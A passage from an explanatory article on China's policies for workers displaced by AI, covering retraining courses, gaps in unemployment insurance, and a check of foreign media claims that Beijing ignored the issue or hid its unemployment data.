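Public courses can help people who have to change employers if the courses are long enough and lead to real vacancies. Shanghai certifies people as an "AI promotion officer" after 40 class hours, roughly one working week. That may be enough to introduce someone to the tools, but Lyu also lists system design, security and knowledge of a customer's industry among the things software companies now need. Shenzhen has tried to tie training to jobs by supporting lead companies that can bring in at least five other firms and offer 300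 jobs between them.

### Who should pay while people look for work?

Liu Enzhi, an associate professor at Tsinghua, argues that social security should give workers a stable income while industries change. This would spread the cost across society, and workers wouldn't have to depend on their employer being generous or still in business.

China already has unemployment insurance. Workers qualify after a year of contributions if they lost their jobs involuntarily, have registered as unemployed and are looking for work. The fund also pays their medical insurance contributions while they receive benefits. But under regulations from 1999, provinces set the benefit below the local minimum wage. A programmer who earned 25,000 yuan a month would receive a small fraction of his old salary.

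The insurance also doesn't cover many of the people AI may affect most. Graduates who never found a first job haven't made the year of contributions it requires, and neither have many freelancers. The October guidelines extend trials of injury insurance for platform workers and encourage people in flexible work to join the main pension scheme, but neither measure replaces lost wages.

It would also be unfair for public insurance to cover the whole cost of replacing workers with AI, because companies would keep the savings while other contributors paid. The Beijing arbitrators made a similar point in the map-data collector's case. Higher benefits would therefore work better alongside severance than in place of it.

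### Was Beijing silent?

The *Daily Mirror* article that IANS relayed on 9 July accused the Communist Party of keeping silent and the government of failing to protect or retrain workers. The accusation of silence was wrong, because by then the annual work report had raised AI and employment, state media had tried to calm people's fears, and the State Council had published its June plan. The criticism about practical help was better supported, because the national government had offered little designed for people who lost their jobs to AI, apart from ordinary labour law and unemployment insurance.

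The Nepalese outlet Hamrakura went further, claiming that China had no policy to retrain displaced workers, create jobs or provide a safety net. ChinaTechNews' *China’s youth unemployment crisis structural transformation driven by AI adoption, govt inaction* (2026) carried an agency summary of the claim on 10 October. The same day, Li Zhong, a vice-minister of human resources, announced the national initiative on AI and jobs. The software plan had promised retraining a month earlier, and unemployment insurance had existed for decades. The October guidelines then covered all three policies that Hamrakura said were missing.

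A narrower criticism would have been more accurate. The General Office gave companies no new duty to keep, retrain or compensate anyone, published no budget and mentioned no company's layoffs. Programmers who lost their jobs in May and June got nothing from the October guidelines, except perhaps easier access to training. Whether workers laid off later get more depends largely on local governments, many of which also have AI adoption targets to meet.

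Hamrakura also accused China of hiding its real unemployment figures. The statistics bureau suspended the youth rate in 2023, when it was at a record high, and resumed publishing it with a new method that excludes students. But the bureau now publishes rates for three age groups every month, including an unflattering youth rate of 17.2 per cent. A more useful complaint is that the published figures don't break down unemployment by occupation, so they can't be used to work out how many programmers are looking for work.
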